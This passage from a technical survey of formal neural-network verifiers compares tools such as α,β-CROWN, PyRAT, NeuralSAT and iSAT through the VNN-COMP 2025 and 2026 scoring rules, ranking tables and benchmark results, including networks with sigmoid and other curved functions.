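Most of this work covers only ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, because Farkas' lemma applies only to linear constraints. For a sigmoid, the checker would also have to confirm that each straight line bounding the curve stays above or below it, which requires reliable bounds on the exponential. cvc5 can produce checkable proofs and accepts the exponential, but it solved none of the sigmoid queries in the electric-motor study.

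dReal's developers described proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers as a feature when they introduced it in 2013. iSAT3 appears to have no such option, although it already records which bounds it used to derive each new one. A proof could list these steps, and the checker could repeat each one with outward rounding. The list would get long when there is little slack, because iSAT then needs many rounds of propagation.

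Even a correct proof from a correct checker usually applies only to the network computed in exact arithmetic. It could show that the neuron with the three terms x, c and −c always outputs at least 0.05, even though rounding makes the 32-bit machine output 0.

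## How the tools compare on the same problems

Developers usually choose the networks, time limits and machines on which they test their verifier, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that started in 2020, gives every tool the same queries. iSAT, dReal and Marabou did not take part in 2025 or 2026, so recent evidence about them is only indirect.

### Rules and scoring

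A benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit. The teams vote on the benchmarks, and those chosen by at least half the teams go into the regular track, which decides the ranking. The others go into a smaller extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries.

Ladner and colleagues ran every tool themselves on rented computers. Each tool's developers chose one of three types of computer that cost the same. One type had 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer virtual processors and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a computer with a graphics processor. The developers also supplied the settings and could use different ones for each benchmark.

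Time limits are short because a benchmark is supposed to take at most six hours in total. A tool has 20 seconds for a query about sentences, 100 seconds for most queries about photographs and 116 seconds for one about ACAS Xu. Tools get no extra points for answering faster, so the score depends on how many queries a tool can settle within seconds or minutes.

A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one costs 150. At these rates, guessing pays only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The organizers then convert the points on each benchmark into a score:

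score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

On NN4Sys, for example, α,β-CROWN earned 1,940 points and PyRAT 1,630, so they scored 100 and 84. A negative total counts as 0, and so does a benchmark that a tool did not attempt. Every benchmark has the same weight, so one query about safety certificates for controllers (cersyve, 12 queries) counts about 90 times as much as one query about sentences (safeNLP, 1,080 queries).

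### The 2026 ranking

| Place | Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Queries solved, out of 3,373 | Benchmarks with a solved query, out of 24 | Average score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 24 | 97.7 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 24 | 94.9 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 24 | 75.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 22 | 78.4 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 19 | 60.5 |
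| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 13 | 81.2 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 11 | 91.0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 20 | 49.2 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 16 | 41.6 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 11 | 59.1 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 12 | 40.8 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 11 | 41.0 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from the results for each benchmark. They show that the overall ranking depends on both how many kinds of network a tool accepts and how well it does on them. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and came seventh. But on the 11 benchmarks where it solved anything, it scored 1,000.5, while PyRAT, third overall, scored 995.4. The overall ranking makes Bright look much weaker than it is on ordinary ReLU networks.

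The averages are also biased, because each one leaves out the benchmarks on which the tool solved nothing. CORA entered NN4Sys and both large sets of photographs but solved no queries in any of them, so its average of 81.2 excludes all three.

Penalties also affected the ranking. NeuralSAT scored 0 on the sentences because the organizers rejected 86 of its answers, most likely because of faulty counterexamples. Without the penalties for these answers, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished with 1,814.7, about one point ahead of PyRAT. The difference between third and fourth place therefore does not show which of the two is better at proving properties.

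A tool's score can fall because of another tool's answers. On the vision transformers, ACT's 200 unconfirmed "unsatisfiable" answers counted as a score of 100, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs scored only 61.5. In 2025, NNV's 190 "unsatisfiable" answers on the photographs with 100 classes likewise reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 67.9.

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators, so one might suspect that the selection favours their tool. It does not explain the first place. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on every one of the other 17, and the only three benchmarks on which it scored less were its own team's.

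### Compared with 2025

The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, with a maximum score of 1,600. The table uses the 2025 results without a tolerance for counterexamples, which Kaulen and colleagues treat as the main ones:

| Tool | Score in 2025 | Share of the maximum | Score in 2026 | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 98% | 2,344.0 | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 89% | 1,725.5 | 72% |
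| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 77% | 1,813.6 | 76% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 62% | 1,055.5 | 44% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 50% | 1,149.5 | 48% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 46% | 489.3 | 20% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 37% | 450.8 | 19% |

CORA dropped from fourth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026, although its score rose. It specialises in simpler networks and solved nothing on the eight benchmarks that were new to the regular track, which include the power grid, the vision transformers and a network with 138 million parameters. Seven of the eight had been in the extended track. All of CORA's 2026 points came from the 16 benchmarks that were already in the regular track in 2025.

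PyRAT kept its share even though the new benchmarks are harder. On NN4Sys, it solved 163 queries, up from 40. However, it also ran on a machine with a graphics processor instead of the one with 64 processors, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Both reports conclude that the best tools compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and combine them with branch and bound, as α,β-CROWN and vibecheck do. A graphics processor does not guarantee a good result, since Agate and ACT also had one but did not do well. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues want fixed benchmarks to measure progress from year to year, less tuning by developers and stricter tests of soundness.

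### Easy queries and hard ones

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple to find out how much a basic verifier can do. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN's bounds, and finally tries those bounds with tuned slopes. It does no splitting and ran without a graphics processor.

SuperSimple solved 46% of the queries and gave 14 wrong answers, all on the logical formulas of the SAT ReLU benchmark. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. A good attack is therefore enough to find most counterexamples, but most proofs need more than one pass of linear bounds.

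The gap varies a lot between benchmarks. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries, so this benchmark hardly distinguishes between verifiers any more. On LinearizeNN, which compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a simpler linear model, it solved only 15 of 60, while most of the tools that split solved all 60.

On the ACAS Xu benchmark, Reluplex needed 110 hours in 2017 to prove the first property on 41 of the 45 networks. The first 45 proofs in the 2026 list of run times appear to cover this property on all 45 networks. PyRAT needed about 73 seconds in total, excluding startup time, and at most 3 seconds for any one network. NeuralSAT took between 11 and 31 seconds per network, and nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, took between 1 and 78. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but it can hardly account for PyRAT being more than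 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

At the other end is a benchmark of image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be robust. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It settled 95% of them. From the full set he picked 60 for the competition, deliberately including many hard ones:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
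| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The choice of queries is a little unfair both to α,β-CROWN and to the other tools. Kaulen chose 18 queries because α,β-CROWN had failed on them, but it had already solved the other 42, an advantage no other tool had. Still, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the two best tools but no proofs, so the tools differ here almost entirely in how many proofs they found.

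### Networks with curved functions

Several benchmarks in the regular track contain sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric functions, and these come closest to what iSAT and dReal are for. The table covers five of them. It leaves out cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, because only some of its networks are vision transformers, which use softmax. A dash means that the tool solved no query, often because it did not enter:

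| Queries solved in 2026 | Computer systems (NN4Sys) | Distorted digits (dist-shift) | Power grid (ml4acopf) | Vision transformers (ViT) | Object detection (YOLO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved functions | sigmoid | sigmoid | sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | softmax | sigmoid |
| Number of queries | 194 | 72 | 69 | 200 | 72 |
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 72 | 68 | 123 | 66 |
| vibecheck | 184 | 72 | 66 | 111 | 64 |
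| PyRAT | 163 | 72 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 | 72 | 48 | 63 | 64 |
| n2v | 37 | 72 | 16 | 20 | – |
| NNV | 31 | 57 | 19 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 61 | 17 | – | 8 |
| CORA | – | 72 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 22 | – | – | – | – |
| SobolBox | – | 8 | 3 | – | – |
| ACT | – | 65, and 7 wrong | – | 200, unconfirmed | – |

The NN4Sys benchmark contains networks used inside computer systems to predict where a database has stored a record, estimate how many records a search will return, or choose the quality of a video stream. The properties limit the prediction error or require that a larger input never gives a smaller output. nnenum handles only ReLU networks but solved 22 queries, so part of the benchmark evidently involves no sigmoid.

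NeuralSAT's results show how much the test conditions matter. In its developers' own comparison, which allowed 500 seconds per query, it solved all 194 queries of this benchmark. In the competition, where the time limit averaged under two minutes, it solved 120 in 2025 and 121 in 2026. The hardware also differed, and the networks may have changed a little.

Marabou's developers contributed the distorted digits benchmark. Its network slants an image of a digit and then classifies the result. The query fixes the image and lets only the distortion vary, so the solver has far fewer free inputs than if every pixel could change. This is probably why six tools solved all 72 instances and even SuperSimple solved 61. The results show that many tools can handle a sigmoid, but the benchmark is no longer hard enough to determine which handles it best.

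In the power-grid benchmark, a ReLU network predicts how to run the power plants, and a second part calculates by how much the prediction violates the physical limits of the grid. Only the second part has curved functions, which had to go into the network because the old version of VNN-LIB could not express a sine. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 queries, up from 63 in 2025, and vibecheck solved 66, although one might expect a network followed by the equations of a physical system to require a general nonlinear solver. The other tools solved far fewer, which shows that a tool can accept these functions without bounding them well.

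The vision transformers remain hard to verify, although they have fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 125 of these queries in 2025 and 123 in 2026, PyRAT solved 83 and then 70, and NeuralSAT solved 67 and then 63. The α,β-CROWN team, which developed the benchmark, left out queries that plain CROWN can easily prove, so the share solved is lower than it would be on ordinary images. Still, no tool except possibly ACT made visible progress over the year. ACT gave 200 answers, but they may be wrong.

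None of these benchmarks consists of networks with only curved activations, like the braking and digit networks on which Grundt and colleagues ran iSAT. We therefore cannot tell from the competition which tool is best on a pure sigmoid network. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on such networks, but they compared versions of α,β-CROWN and did not include iSAT.

### Networks used as controllers

VNN-COMP includes some control problems, converted into queries about a single network. The cersyve benchmark does this with a safety certificate, a second network that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the set in one step. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever, so the verifier doesn't have to follow it through many steps the way iSAT3 followed the inverted pendulum.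 The difficulty is finding a suitable certificate. Given the certificates, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 queries, PyRAT and CORA solved 11 each, and NNV solved 5.

Another benchmark, lsnc, asks solvers to check Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor drone. Its developers trained a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's equations of motion, so a solver needs no trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 queries, while NNV and PyRAT found 9 and 8 counterexamples, respectively, and no proofs. The network has 275 parameters, so size is a poor guide to difficulty here, as it was in iSAT's braking tests. A proof about the imitation guarantees nothing about the real equations unless someone also bounds the difference between the two.

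The extended track had a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each, n2v 39 and NNV 19. α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs, while vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, vibecheck and PyRAT must each have returned a counterexample for at least one query that α,β-CROWN proved. None of the three received a penalty, so at least one counterexample probably passed only because of the tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs.

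ARCH-COMP is the more relevant competition for controllers that act repeatedly. Sasaki and colleagues report that the 2026 edition had four tools and twelve benchmarks. CORA and NNV can analyse such control loops, but this ability does not affect their VNN-COMP rankings. The VNN-COMP ranking alone is therefore not enough reason to choose α,β-CROWN over CORA to verify a braking controller over five seconds.

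### Do different tools solve different queries?

Researchers at Leiden University found that leading verifiers solve different instances. If so, running two of them side by side can solve more instances than running the better one alone.

On the ACAS Xu problems, NeuralSAT proved all 139 properties that hold, while NNV proved 130. For example, NNV failed to prove the first property for one network, which NeuralSAT proved in 13 seconds. But on one query with a counterexample, NNV found it in about 7 seconds and NeuralSAT returned no answer. NNV starts by running the network on sample inputs, which is sometimes the quickest way to find a counterexample.

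How much a second tool adds depends on the first. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The exceptions were the vision transformers, where ACT's higher total came from unconfirmed answers, and the photographs with 200 classes, where vibecheck found one more counterexample. Tools with equal totals may have solved different queries, but α,β-CROWN solved every query on 13 of the benchmarks, so a second tool could add nothing there. A second tool is likely to help more if the first is PyRAT or NeuralSAT, or if the network is unlike those in the competition.

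If two verifiers with different methods both return "unsatisfiable", the result is less likely to come from a bug in one of them, especially if they share little code. NeuralSAT uses methods from auto_LiRPA, a library by α,β-CROWN's developers, and SuperSimple builds directly on auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could cause errors in all three tools. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, would be a more independent check.

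### All the tools side by side

The next table compares the general solvers with the specialised ones. "Complete" assumes unlimited time and exact arithmetic. "Smooth" means sigmoid, tanh and similar functions. The last column gives the largest network on which each tool has proved a property in the tests discussed so far, so it depends on what people have tried as well as on what the tool can do.

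| Tool | Method | Activation functions | Complete for ReLU | Complete for smooth | Relation kept between neurons | Hardware | Availability | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSAT | intervals, clause learning | any formula built from its operators | no | no | none, only intervals | CPU | research and evaluation only | 1,176 sigmoid neurons |
| dReal | intervals with a tolerance | almost any | up to δ | up to δ | none, only intervals | CPU | open source | mostly small controllers |
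| MathSAT, cvc5 | linear arithmetic, lines added as needed | ReLU, formulas with exponentials | yes | no | linear constraints | CPU | cvc5 is open source | 64 ReLU neurons |
| Marabou | linear programming, splitting | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and others | yes | no | linear constraints | CPU | open source, commercial use allowed | 6 layers of 256 ReLU neurons |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting | almost any | yes | no | bounds written in terms of the inputs | GPU or CPU | public code, sometimes needs Gurobi | 138 million parameters |
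| NeuralSAT | linear bounds, clause learning | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and others | yes | no | as α,β-CROWN, plus linear constraints | GPU | public code, needs Gurobi | 138 million parameters |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | yes | no | shared error terms | GPU or CPU | closed source, free for academic research | 138 million parameters |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | any function applied neuron by neuron | not claimed | no | shared error terms | GPU or CPU | public code, needs MATLAB | about 7 million parameters |
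| NNV | star sets | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | yes, with exact stars | no | shared coefficients with linear inequalities | CPU, GPU for its statistical mode | public code, needs MATLAB | about 7 million parameters |
| nnenum | zonotopes and star sets | ReLU, max pooling | yes | not accepted | as NNV | CPU | public code | 138 million parameters |

The network with 138 million parameters is VGG16, an image classifier. Its queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. In 2025 nnenum proved 14 without a graphics processor. Because nnenum enumerates ReLU cases, its success suggests that many of the queries leave few neurons unstable. These results therefore do not show that the tools can verify any network of this size.

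### Where this leaves iSAT

None of the tests described here runs iSAT and a specialised verifier on the same neural network queries. Grundt and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and the two latest competitions did not include it. Cimatti and colleagues compared iSAT3 with MathSAT and dReal, but on formulas about hybrid systems and mathematical inequalities.

iSAT would probably have scored badly under the competition's rules, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Even with the fastest encoding, its finished runs on the braking networks took about 8 minutes on average, longer than most of the competition's time limits. It also has its own input language, so it would need a translator for every kind of layer in the benchmarks.

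A verifier with linear bounds would probably also do better on the braking networks, because they have only three inputs and splitting the inputs works well when there are so few. On LinearizeNN, whose networks have four inputs, eight verifiers solved every query. But those networks use ReLU, and a sigmoid has no exact linear pieces for a verifier to use, so better results on the braking networks are only an expectation.

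Existing results don't allow a numerical comparison of speed between the two kinds of tool. iSAT completed 119 proofs out of 360 queries on the digit networks, with a limit of four hours per query. GenBaB proved 71 of 93 images on a digit network with six layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. This difference doesn't establish that GenBaB is faster, because each iSAT proof rules out only one wrong label, while each GenBaB proof rules out all of them, and the networks, training and image sets also differ. A query on which iSAT ran out of time may be hard for every tool, or it may have a counterexample that a gradient attack would find in a second.

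The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. Grundt and colleagues translated their networks from ONNX files, which α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the other tools read directly. Someone with those files would only have to write the braking and digit queries in VNN-LIB and run the tools with the same four-hour limit.
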